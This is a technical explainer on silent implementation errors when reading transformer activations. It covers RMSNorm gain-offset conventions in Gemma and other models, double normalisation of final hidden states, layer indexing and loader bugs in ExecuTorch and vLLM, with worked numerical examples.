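# Implementation errors in reading transformer activations: normalisation, attention scaling and activation import

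## How research pipelines read activations out of a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token in the sequence. Interpretability researchers copy activations out of the running model and treat their directions and distances as evidence about what the model represents. For example, they might check whether the vector for fear is closer to the one for panic than to the one for calm. A mistake in the code that copies or analyses activations may not stop the program. The program can still return vectors with the right number of entries and plausible angles between them, even though they come from a computation the model never performed.

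### From token to logit

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) uses Gemma 2 27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download under Google's terms. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, 46 layers, and activation vectors of 4,608 numbers. Suppose the word "afraid" in a text forms one token. The model first retrieves that token's 4,608 numbers from its embedding table. These start the residual stream, the running vector at that token's position to which every later block adds its output.

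Each layer holds two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Both receive a normalised copy of the stream. With $x_\ell$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, one layer computes

$$\tilde{x}_\ell = x_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell)), \qquad x_{\ell+1} = \tilde{x}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde{x}_\ell)).$$

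Gemma 2 also normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The stream is not normalised, and its vectors get longer with depth. Hollowell measured a mean length of roughly 940 at the lowest layer, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last.

Two kinds of normalisation layer are common. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$ and adds a learned bias $b$:

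$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} \odot g + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \quad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, such as $10^{-5}$, that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm drops the mean and the bias. In the form that *LEMON* (2023), a paper on enlarging trained models, gives with the constant written out, it is

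$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2+\epsilon}} \odot g.$$

With all gains at 1 and no bias, LayerNorm turns the vector (3, 4) into (−1, 1), and RMSNorm turns it into about (0.85, 1.13). The two agree if and only if the coordinates average to zero.

Zhang and Sennrich introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). They suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little to LayerNorm's success. In their experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model. It has since become the usual choice; the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use it. Some families, including Gemma 2, store the gain minus 1, so the code has to multiply by $1+w$, where $w$ is the stored value.

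RMSNorm can hide part of a scaling error. Multiplying its input by a constant multiplies the root mean square by the same constant, so the output doesn't change (Zhang and Sennrich call this re-scaling invariance). Before the gain, every normalised vector has the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 68 for Gemma 2 27B. If faulty code doubles the residual stream at some layer, the next block receives the same normalised input and returns the same output. But that output is added to a stream twice as long, so its relative weight is halved.

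The division also makes these layers awkward to analyse. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that a program can fold the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias into neighbouring weight matrices ahead of time, but it cannot fold in the division, because the divisor depends on the input.

Inside the attention block, three matrices turn each normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. An attention block runs many such computations side by side, and each one is a head. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, a head computes

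$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)V,$$

where $d_h$ is the head dimension, the length of a query or key. The mask $M$ puts minus infinity wherever a token would attend to a later one. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ is the attention scale, and it governs how sharply the weights concentrate. Take two earlier tokens whose keys have dot products of 16 and 0 with the current query, and a head dimension of 64. Division by 8 gives scores of 2 and 0, hence weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Without the division, the first token would receive practically all the weight.

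After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Hooks, reimplementations and files

The most direct way to obtain an activation is to attach a function, called a hook, to one component of the original model. Whenever the component runs, the software passes its input or output to the hook. The model still uses the developer's weights and arithmetic, so the risk is putting the hook in the wrong place. A hook on an attention block's output captures what the block will add to the residual stream, not the stream after the addition. A hook on a normalisation layer captures the raw stream if it reads the layer's input, or the rescaled copy if it reads the output.

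Layer numbering is also a convention. In the second study of *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) numbers the stream after the first layer as layer 0 and treats the embedding table separately. Someone who counts the embeddings as layer 0 would label the same vector layer 1. Token positions need similar care, because many pipelines put a special marker before the text and add padding tokens to shorter texts in a batch, and the model computes activations for those as well.

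Some researchers instead rewrite the architecture in their own code and load the developer's weights into it. The TransformerLens library offers this through its older interface, HookedTransformer. Researchers can then save, edit or replace any internal activation while the model runs, but the rewritten code has to match the original in every detail, including the orientation of each weight matrix, how the weights file stores the normalisation gain, the attention scale, the value of $\epsilon$ and the encoding of token positions.

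Such a conversion may also change the weights on purpose. By default, HookedTransformer folds LayerNorm and centres the weights, which changes the intermediate activations but is meant to preserve the model's predictions. Since version 3, TransformerLens has recommended another interface, TransformerBridge, which keeps the weights as distributed by Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Its logits and activations match Hugging Face's, and a compatibility mode reproduces the older values. Two people who both use TransformerLens can therefore get different vectors for the same token. Hollowell reports that he used raw weights, with folding and centring switched off, and a reader could not reproduce his numbers without that information.

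Stored activations let later researchers work without running the model. Hollowell's released set of emotion vectors has 171 × 46 × 4,608 entries, about 145 megabytes in single precision, and anyone can recompute the geometry from it without a graphics processor. Storing one layer's activations for the 25.1 million tokens in his natural text collection would take about 230 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Researchers therefore keep summaries, which limit what anyone can compute later. Hollowell's run over this text kept complete token-by-token projections onto the emotion vectors for only 723 of 47,274 documents. It did not keep the length of each token's activation, which is needed to convert a projection into an exact cosine.

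A file of saved activations needs to come with the model version, the layer and the numbering convention used for it, the token positions, the number format, and any normalisation or averaging applied before saving. A reader who guesses one of these wrong will still get an array of the expected shape, so the error can go unnoticed.

### What researchers compute from the vectors

Hollowell's two studies illustrate the full pipeline. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reported that vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 form a pattern familiar from psychology, with a main axis from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and a second from calm to agitated (arousal). Hollowell repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no training as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for each combination of an emotion with one of 100 topics, 205,200 in all.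 Hollowell ran every story through Gemma, averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onward, averaged again over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. From each vector, he then removed the directions that account for half the variance in 500 emotionally neutral dialogues. At layer 31, two thirds of the way through the network, the first axis accounted for 26.7 per cent of the variance (about 27 in Claude) and correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness (0.81 in Claude). The second axis correlated at 0.67 with arousal ratings, but only with the full set of emotions and only late in the network, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. His second study applied the pipeline to base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes, and all six models showed the pattern. The larger models spread the variance over more directions.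 Instruction tuning changed no preregistered measure at the two-thirds layer by more than the threshold he had set in advance.

These results use a few measures common in the field, which a toy example with two coordinates can illustrate. Suppose the mean activation is (11, 2) on texts about being afraid, (11, 1) on texts about being scared and (8, −3) on texts about being calm. The mean of these three is (10, 0).

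A *difference-of-means vector* is the mean activation on texts about one concept minus the mean over all concepts. The three vectors here are (1, 2), (1, 1) and (−2, −3). The subtraction removes what all the texts have in common, in this case the large first coordinate.

*Cosine similarity* is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, regardless of length. Afraid and scared score 0.95, while afraid and calm score −0.99. If the researcher had forgotten to subtract the overall mean, afraid and calm would have scored 0.86 and appeared similar. Hollowell found a similarity of 0.987 between afraid and scared in Gemma 2 27B.

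*Principal components* are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the vectors' variance each captures. The first component of the toy set runs roughly from calm to afraid and captures 99 per cent of the variance. Hollowell's first component captures 26.7 per cent, which is a large share for 171 emotions in 4,608 dimensions.

*Representational similarity analysis* compares two sets of vectors by computing the cosine for every pair of concepts in each set and then correlating the two tables of cosines. If the three toy pairs score 0.95, −0.99 and −0.98 in one layer and 0.90, −0.80 and −0.85 in another, the tables correlate above 0.99, even though no individual value is the same. The method doesn't match individual coordinates between the sets, so it can compare models of different widths. Hollowell used it on models with 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 coordinates, with 14,535 pairs in each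 table. He measured the tables' agreement by cosine, which exceeded 0.99 in all nine comparisons.

The *logit lens* passes a vector from an intermediate layer through the model's final normalisation and unembedding, as if that layer were the last, to produce a ranking of the vocabulary. Hollowell applied it to each emotion vector of Gemma 2 27B and looked up the rank of the emotion's own word. The median rank among the 256,000 tokens was about 20,200 at layer 21 and about 5,400 at layer 23.

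### Silent errors

A silent error is an implementation mistake that raises no exception and leaves the results looking plausible. A mistake here means that the code performs a different computation from the one the researcher intends and describes. Rounding noise and unusual methods can shift results, but they are not mistakes in this sense. A failure that produces obviously invalid output is not a silent error either, even if the program raises no exception. For example, when Hollowell tried the 16-bit number format float16, values at layer 31 came out as "not a number".

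Rounding noise arises when code performs the intended computation with a limited number of digits. Higher precision reduces this noise but does not correct a formula with a missing term. A researcher can measure the noise by repeating part of the computation at higher precision. Hollowell did so with 40 stories per emotion, and the worst-affected vector still had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its more precise counterpart.

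Implementation errors are harder to distinguish from defensible method choices, because the size of the effect does not separate the two. Direct logit attribution, which estimates how much one component of a model contributes to a given token's score, usually holds the divisor of the final normalisation fixed, although removing the component would change it. Baroni and colleagues compared this shortcut with the exact calculation for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small and found an average discrepancy of about 49 per cent of the average true effect. Despite this large distortion, the shortcut is an approximation open to criticism rather than a bug, because researchers use it knowingly and say so.

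The logit lens involves a similar choice: whether to apply the final normalisation before the unembedding. To list the words that each emotion vector promotes, Hollowell multiplied the vectors by the unembedding alone, reasoning that the normalisation suits full residual states but amplifies irrelevant directions in a difference between means. When the normalisation was included, "guilt" disappeared from the top five words for the "guilty" vector. Either version is legitimate if the author states which one was used. It would be an error to report a projection without normalisation while using an unembedding into which the library had already folded the normalisation's gain.

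The clearest case is Hollowell's choice between two adjacent layers. He had decided in advance to read each model at two thirds of its depth. For the smallest model, which has 26 layers, that is 17.33, so he read layer 17 and registered layer 18 as a check. In the base version, the correlation with arousal ratings was 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. This difference of 0.157 is nearly as large as the rise of 0.168 that he observed from the smallest to the largest base model. Using layer 18 for the smallest model reduces that rise to 0.012. Because he reported both layers, readers can see how fragile the comparison is. If an indexing error had returned layer 18 labelled as layer 17, the result would also have been 0.656, and readers could not have detected the error from that number.

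Researchers are more likely to notice an error in the forward pass than one in the analysis code, because only the former can change the text the model writes. The forward pass is the computation from embedding to logits, and an error inside it reaches every later layer. Wrong gains in an early normalisation layer, for example, give all later blocks inputs unlike those they were trained on, and the model's text often degenerates into repetition or nonsense. A milder distortion may leave the text fluent. The analysis code runs after the program has copied the activations out, so a researcher may average over padding tokens, save the wrong layer or normalise a vector twice without changing the model's text. Fluent output is therefore some evidence against a gross fault in the forward pass but no evidence about the analysis. Many studies lack even this evidence. Hollowell's extraction, for example,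 runs Gemma on stories that another model wrote and never has Gemma generate text, so a researcher who wanted to inspect its output would have to generate some separately.

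## Leaving out or doubling the RMSNorm offset

Some model files store the RMSNorm gain directly, while others, such as Gemma 2's, store the gain minus 1. Both kinds contain one number per coordinate, so code written for one convention will load the other without raising an exception. If the file stores the gain minus 1 as $w$, code that omits the 1 multiplies by $w$ instead of $1+w$. Code that adds the 1 after another program has already added it multiplies by $2+w$.

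### Why some models store the gain minus 1

Either convention can express any gain. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, implements both. Its Gemma version of the layer starts every weight $w$ at 0 and multiplies by $1+w$, while its ordinary version, for Llama and similar models, starts every weight at 1 and multiplies by $w$. An untrained layer therefore has a gain of 1 either way, and the choice affects only training and rounding.

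Many developers train with weight decay, which pulls each stored number slightly towards zero at every step. If the stored number is the gain, decay pulls the gain towards 0 and tends to switch the coordinate off, whereas if it is $w$, decay pulls the gain towards 1, where the layer passes on the normalised vector unchanged. Liu, Costello and Costello (2025), in *Zero-centered Re-parameterization of LayerNorm*, recommend storing $w$ partly for this reason.

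Their other reason is precision, since floating-point numbers lie closer together near 0 than near 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for model weights, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart, so a gain of 1.003 rounds to 1. If the file stores $w = 0.003$, the rounding error is below 0.00001. The practical benefit is unproven. When Liu and his colleagues trained 500-million-parameter models from scratch to compare the conventions, the differences were largely within noise.

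According to Alibaba Cloud, some normalisation weights in Qwen3 became abnormally large during training, so its successor, Qwen3-Next, changed convention and stores $w$, with weight decay applied to it. In Google's *Source code for maxtext.layers.normalizations*, part of a library for training language models, the Qwen3-Next layer is an RMSNorm, and only its stored weights are centred on zero. The layer doesn't subtract the mean of the activations, though a reader could think it does because Qwen's model card calls it "zero-centered and weight-decayed layernorm".

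That file also shows that one model can use both conventions. The normalisation layers before Qwen3-Next's attention and MLP blocks store $w$, but a gated normalisation layer inside some of its attention blocks stores the gain itself. A conversion script that adds 1 to every normalisation weight in Qwen3-Next would therefore make the gated layers' gains too large by 1.

The name "Gemma" does not reliably show whether a model adds 1 to the stored weight, either. A contributor to Hugging Face's forum reports in *Contributing Gemma 4 support and ONNX export optimizations* that Gemma 4 has gone back to multiplying by the stored weight without adding 1. open-machine's *gemma-4-E2B-FlashNorm* supports this indirectly. It is a copy of a small Gemma 4 model whose makers folded the gains of two normalisation layers per block into the neighbouring matrices and set those layers' weights to 1. The copy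 runs in unmodified Hugging Face software and computes the same function as the original. If that software added 1, those layers would have a gain of 2. The MLP would then receive inputs twice as large, and because it is not linear, its output would change by more than a constant factor.

| Model and layer | Stored number | Gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | $w$ | $1+w$ | Hollowell |
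| Gemma 3, including the layers that normalise queries and keys | $w$ | $1+w$ | vLLM's code |
| Qwen3-Next, before attention and MLP blocks | $w$ | $1+w$ | Google's code |
| Qwen3-Next, gated layer | gain | stored number | Google's code |
| Llama | gain | stored number | vLLM's code |
| Olmo 3, layer that normalises across all heads | gain | stored number | Google's code |
| Gemma 4 | gain | stored number | forum post; open-machine's folded copy |

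Gemma's version of the layer also differs from Llama's in when it rounds. Both compute the normalised vector in 32-bit precision. Llama-style code then converts the vector to the model's lower precision and multiplies by the gain, whereas Gemma-style code multiplies before converting. With a normalised coordinate of 1.3 and a gain of 1.5, Gemma's order gives 1.953 in bfloat16 and Llama's gives 1.945. This 0.4 per cent difference is similar to other rounding noise in that format and far smaller than a typical offset error.

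The offset and the order of rounding are independent choices. The *rms_norm* function in Modular's software for running models has a separate setting for each. Google's Qwen3-Next layer adds the offset but converts to lower precision before multiplying. In bfloat16 it also adds the 1 after converting $w$, so when $w$ is 0.003 the sum rounds to 1 and the precision advantage is lost.

### What the error does to each coordinate

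Let $n$ be the vector after RMSNorm's division but before its gain, and let $g_i = 1 + w_i$ be the correct gain for coordinate $i$. The correct output is $y_i = n_i g_i$. The two errors give

$$y_i^{\text{missing}} = n_i w_i = y_i - n_i, \qquad y_i^{\text{double}} = n_i(2+w_i) = y_i + n_i.$$

A missing offset therefore subtracts the normalised vector from the correct output, and a doubled offset adds it. The two mistakes are equally large and point in opposite directions. As multiples of the correct value, they are

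$$\frac{y_i^{\text{missing}}}{y_i} = \frac{w_i}{1+w_i} = 1-\frac{1}{g_i}, \qquad \frac{y_i^{\text{double}}}{y_i} = \frac{2+w_i}{1+w_i} = 1+\frac{1}{g_i}.$$

The missing or extra 1 matters less as the gain gets larger. Hollowell reports that the weights of Gemma 2 27B's final normalisation layer range from about −1.10 to 81.50. The table shows the effect at both ends of that range and at some values between them.

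| $w$ | Correct gain | Offset missing | Ratio to correct | Offset doubled | Ratio to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | −0.10 | −1.10 | 11 | 0.90 | −9 |
| −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 11 | 1.10 |
| 81.50 | 82.50 | 81.50 | 0.99 | 83.50 | 1.01 |

At the top of the range, either error changes the coordinate by about 1 per cent. At $w = 0.1$, a missing offset removes 91 per cent of the coordinate. A missing offset reverses the coordinate's sign for $w$ between −1 and 0, while a doubled offset reverses it only for $w$ between −2 and −1, an interval that includes the lowest weight in Hollowell's range. Because the ratio varies between coordinates, the error changes the angles between vectors as well as their lengths.

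The same subtraction gives the effect on a logit lens, because each logit is a dot product with the normalised state. Leaving out the offset makes each logit too low by the score its token would get if every gain were 1, and doubling the offset makes it too high by the same amount.

Suppose a model with two coordinates has a normalised vector of (1.4, 0.2) and weights $w$ of (0.1, 9). The correct gains are 1.1 and 10, so the final state is (1.54, 2). If the unembedding column for "fear" is (1, 0) and the one for "door" is (0, 0.7), the correct logits are 1.54 for "fear" and 1.40 for "door", so "fear" ranks first. Without the offset, the state becomes (0.14, 1.8), the logits become 0.14 and 1.26, and "door" ranks first. With the offset doubled, "fear" still ranks first, but its lead grows from 0.14 to 1.40, an error that a researcher who looked only at the top word would miss.

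The error also accumulates inside the forward pass. Gemma 2 27B has 185 normalisation layers, one before and one after every attention and MLP block, plus a final one. Suppose every weight in them is 0.1. If the loader omits the offset, each layer multiplies by 0.1 instead of 1.1, so each attention block receives an input 11 times too small. Its queries and keys shrink by the same factor, so their dot products are 121 times too small and the head spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. The normalisation layer after the block has the same error, so the vector the block adds to the residual stream is about a tenth as long as it should be. If the offset is doubled instead, the dot products are about 3.6 times too large, attention concentrates too sharply, and each block's output is nearly twice as long as it should be.

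Real weights vary, so these factors are only illustrative, but they show why the same mistake can be subtle in analysis code and severe in the model itself. Omitting the offset in a loader distorts every layer, while omitting it in a logit lens distorts one normalisation step. In Gemma 2 27B, the error at that step barely affects the coordinates with the largest gains.

### Two loading faults

ExecuTorch is PyTorch's software for running models on phones and other small devices. Its RMSNorm layer multiplies by the stored weight, so a loader has to add 1 to Gemma's weights before passing them to the layer. ExecuTorch's Gemma scripts for Qualcomm chips added the 1 when they downloaded the model from Hugging Face. They skipped this step when the user supplied an already converted file through the `--checkpoint` option, so every normalisation layer multiplied by $w$ instead of $1 + w$.

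A contributor who proposed a fix to ExecuTorch reported that all of the model's normalisation layers, at least 36 of them, produced garbage output. The program raised no exception. The fault appeared with every quantisation setting (method of compressing the weights to fewer bits), which matters for diagnosis because people who see nonsense from a compressed model are likely to suspect the compression first. Downloading the same model through the other path would have been a better test, since only the handling of the weights differed.

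The other fault occurred in vLLM and came from combining two programs that each worked correctly alone. llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, stores models in a file format called GGUF. Its converter adds 1 to a Gemma model's normalisation weights so that llama.cpp can multiply by the stored values directly. vLLM can also read GGUF files, but its Gemma layer is written for weights stored as $w$ and adds 1 itself. A Gemma model converted by llama.cpp and loaded in vLLM therefore has gains of $2+w$ instead of $1+w$.

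vLLM's developers dealt with this for Gemma 3 by subtracting 1 during loading. The Gemma 3 code in vLLM checks whether the file is in GGUF format and, if so, subtracts 1 from every weight whose name ends in "norm.weight". That rule also covers the layers that normalise queries and keys. The Gemma 2 loader lacked the subtraction. In a test with a GGUF copy of the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, vLLM produced gibberish that mixed Arabic, East Asian, Cyrillic, Greek and Latin scripts. With the subtraction in place, the output was coherent.

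The repaired model also answered four of ten questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. This is weak evidence that the repair was complete, because random guessing would get four or more right about 22 per cent of the time.

Another set of fixes, proposed for vLLM (2026) in March, covers Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 files in GGUF format. One corrects a separate fault in the embeddings that could also produce gibberish, so gibberish alone does not show that the offset is wrong. For the normalisation layers, the proposal uses the ordinary RMSNorm for GGUF files, which multiplies by the stored number. This is as valid as subtracting 1 from the stored number and letting the Gemma layer add it back. But a programmer who switched to the ordinary layer without removing the subtraction would leave the offset out instead of doubling it.

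In both projects, somebody noticed the faults by reading text that the model had written. A researcher who only collects activations from existing texts would not get that warning, and averaging over hundreds of stories would still produce stable means even though the computation was wrong. Comparing outputs with those of a reference implementation would catch the fault.

### Guessing the convention from the weights

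When the documentation doesn't state the convention, the mean of the stored weights may indicate it, provided training has moved them only a little. Weights trained as $w$ start at 0 and those trained as gains start at 1, so a mean near 0 suggests that the code should add 1, and a mean near 1 suggests that it should not.

Hollowell warns that this test can fail on Gemma 2's final normalisation layer. The layer uses $1+w$, but its weights are large, with a maximum of 81.50. A researcher who expected a mean near 0 would conclude that the file stores gains and leave out the offset. Hollowell advises confirming the convention from the architecture instead.

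The test can also lead a reader to add 1 wrongly, if a layer stores the gains themselves and weight decay has brought their mean close to 0. A correct gain of 0.1 would then become 1.1, eleven times the correct value. Liu and colleagues compared normalisation weights across several open models and found that those of Llama 3, Phi 4 and Olmo 2 lie between 0 and 1. They suspect that weight decay pulled them towards zero.

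They report that the mean gain of a single normalisation layer in Gemma 3 can reach about 300 and is negative in some layers. They take the negative values as a sign that "something very weird happened during training", but never mention that Gemma's code adds 1 to the stored weights. If they plotted the stored weights unchanged, a layer with a plotted mean of −0.3 has an average gain of 0.7, which is unremarkable. Adding 1 would hardly change the values near 300, so their main observation that Gemma has very large gains would stand.

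A reader can check the architecture by finding the line where the layer multiplies by its weight and seeing whether it adds 1 there. For Gemma 2, the right treatment also depends on the file, because Hugging Face's files hold $w$ and llama.cpp's GGUF files hold $1+w$. A library may also add the 1 while loading the weights and then show the user the changed numbers. Hollowell's range of −1.10 to 81.50 would look plausible either way, and a reader knows to add 1 only because he states that he exported the raw weights. Anyone who exports normalisation weights for others to use should therefore record whether the numbers already include the added 1.

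No published interpretability result is known to have changed because of a missing or doubled offset. The ExecuTorch and vLLM faults affected software for running models, and neither project reported any effect on a study. Hollowell warns replicators about the offset and says that his logit-lens code applies it explicitly. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that such errors are rare in research, because few studies publish the comparison with a reference implementation that would reveal one.

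## Normalising the final state twice

In another normalisation error, researchers applied the model's final normalisation to a state that had already passed through it, which contributed to a finding they later withdrew. The mistake is easy to make because the most common software for running open models returns the last layer's state already normalised but the earlier layers' states raw.

### What the library returns

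Hugging Face's Transformers library can return a list of hidden states, its name for the residual stream at successive depths. The list has one entry for the embeddings and one for each layer, so a 12-layer model gives 13 entries, all of the same shape. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, explains that in Llama and Qwen2 models with $L$ layers, entries 1 to $L-1$ hold the raw stream, but entry $L$ holds the stream after the final normalisation. The list therefore omits the raw stream after the last layer, and a researcher who wants it has to hook the input of the final normalisation layer.

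A user could easily miss this, because Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* mentions only the output of each layer and the embeddings when it describes the list. It warns in a separate note that the list's last entry may differ from the model's "last hidden state", because some models normalise that state before returning it. In the forum thread *Last layer hidden state*, a GPT-2 user who had 13 entries asked whether the last one came from before or after the final LayerNorm.

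This error is easy to make when applying the logit lens at every depth with a loop that normalises each entry and multiplies it by the unembedding. The loop is correct for every entry except the last, which it normalises a second time. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a logit-lens study of how models count characters, avoids the problem by normalising a vector only if it is not already the output of a normalisation layer.

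A wrong prediction from the last entry can have causes other than double normalisation. In another forum thread, *Outputs.hidden_states[0][-1] always returns the same logit regardless of the question*, a user's loop normalised and unembedded every entry, and the last one didn't reproduce the model's answer. The second normalisation may have contributed, but the loop also read the prediction at the first position only, although the states at the first step of generation cover the whole prompt. The attention mask prevents later tokens from influencing that position, which would explain why the user got the same result for every question.

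Normalisation makes vector lengths nearly constant across texts, so similar lengths suggest that an entry is already normalised. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025), the lengths of the last token's vector at the final layer cluster around 140 for Llama-3.1-8B and between about 300 and 330 for Qwen2.5-7B. The division alone would give lengths of 64 and about 60, the square roots of the models' widths, and the gains account for the rest. A second normalisation also produces similar lengths across texts, so this check is useful only before the code applies its own normalisation.

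The change of convention at the last entry can also affect researchers who never apply a normalisation. Tsatsos trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. An automatic procedure chose the layer for each of eight training runs per model family. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it chose the last layer in one run, so that run's probe read normalised states while the other seven read raw ones. This probably mattered little, because Tsatsos rescaled every coordinate to the same spread before training, which cancels a fixed gain, though not the division by each token's root mean square.

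### Why the second pass matters

Let $N(x) = g \odot x / \mathrm{rms}(x)$ be the final RMSNorm, where $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the coordinates, and ignore the tiny constant $\epsilon$. Applying it twice gives

$$N(N(x)) = \frac{g \odot N(x)}{\mathrm{rms}(N(x))} = \frac{g \odot g \odot x \,/\, \mathrm{rms}(x)}{\mathrm{rms}(g \odot x) \,/\, \mathrm{rms}(x)} = \frac{g^2 \odot x}{\mathrm{rms}(g \odot x)},$$

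where $g^2$ means that each gain is multiplied by itself. The second division only changes the vector's length. The second multiplication by the gain does the damage, because it increases the relative weight of coordinates with large gains. If every gain equals the same positive number $c$, two passes give $cx/\mathrm{rms}(x)$, exactly the result of one pass. With unequal gains, the direction changes for most inputs.

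Gemma 2 27B's final gains run from about −0.10 to 82.50, so a second pass would enlarge the coordinate with the largest gain by a further factor of 82.5 relative to a coordinate with a gain of 1. It would also give any coordinate with a negative gain the wrong sign, because applying the gain twice multiplies the coordinate by the gain's square, which is positive.

Normalising twice can change the predicted word, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose the gains are (2, 1) and the raw final state is (1, 3). One pass gives (0.89, 1.34), which points along (2, 3). A second pass gives (1.57, 1.18), which points along (4, 3). Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0) for "London" and (0, 1) for "Paris", so that their logits are the first and second coordinates. After one pass, "Paris" ranks first with a probability of 61 per cent. After two passes, "London" ranks first with 60 per cent.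 Because the top probability barely changes, the second result does not look wrong.

LayerNorm has an additional problem, because its bias from the first pass goes through the second. Let $N$ now stand for LayerNorm. In the notation of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), where $P$ subtracts the mean of the coordinates and $\sigma(x)$ is the divisor, two passes give

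$$\frac{g \odot P\big(g \odot Px/\sigma(x) + b\big)}{\sigma(N(x))} + b.$$

Normalising the final state a second time leaves it unchanged for every input only if all the gains are equal and positive and all the biases are equal.

For RMSNorm, a researcher who has saved only the doubly normalised vectors can repair them, provided no gain is zero. Dividing each coordinate by its gain twice recovers the raw state up to an unknown positive factor, and normalising the result once gives the correct final state. The length of the raw state is lost, but the logits do not depend on it. Coordinates with very small gains may have large rounding errors.

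### Answers that a model can hold but not select

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked why a language model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though a researcher can decode the right one from its intermediate layers. They took two measurements at the first token of the answer. "Read" tests whether the correct token can be recovered from the middle of the network. "Write" tests whether that token has the highest final logit among tokens that contain a letter or digit.

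The questions came from PopQA, a collection of facts such as who wrote a given book. Ruscio and Thompson used 500 facts to evaluate each model and another 1,500 to train two of their decoding methods. The main study covers eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: four from the Llama 3 series, three from Qwen2.5, and Mistral 7B. The revised version adds five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

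An answer counted as readable if its best score between 40 and 90 per cent of the model's depth beat the best scores of up to eight decoys, all answers to other questions of the same type. In the revised results for the eight main models, the correct token was readable with the logit lens in 23 to 42 per cent of the failures, and with the two trained methods in 33 to 43 per cent and 27 to 31 per cent. A control probe trained on random labels reached 10 to 15 per cent, so the decoys and the training procedure alone do not account for the result.

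They then tested whether more support for the right answer would be enough to select it. For each failure, they set the component of the final normalised state along the correct token's unembedding direction to its median across the model's own successes. This ranked the correct token first in 83.0 to 92.2 per cent of failures, against at most 0.6 per cent for a random change of the same size. The edit requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used to correct a model. It also affects only the start of the answer. When the model continued generating text after the edit, the full answer was correct in 30.5 to 38.0 per cent of the failures.

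### How far the second pass moved the logits

All these final-state measurements depend on extracting the right vector. The code for the submitted version of the paper took the last returned hidden state, which was already normalised, and normalised it again before the unembedding. Ruscio and Thompson measured the effect by reconstructing each model's logits from the extracted state and checking, on 50 questions per model, whether the top token matched that of an ordinary run.

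| Model | Top token matches, normalised once | Top token matches, normalised twice | Correlation with the model's logits, normalised twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 72% | 0.970 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96% | 78% | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 84% | 0.988 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 96% | 88% | 0.988 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 16% | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 98% | 56% | 0.954 |
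| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 64% | 0.953 |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 84% | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 34% | not given |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98% | 12% | not given |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 2% | not given |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | not given |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 26% | not given |

With a single normalisation, the top token matched in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. In the Qwen3 models, every remaining mismatch came from an exact tie in the model's own logits. Ruscio and Thompson could not establish the cause of the mismatches in the other eight models, but they mention rounding as a possibility, since the ordinary run computes its logits in 16-bit precision.

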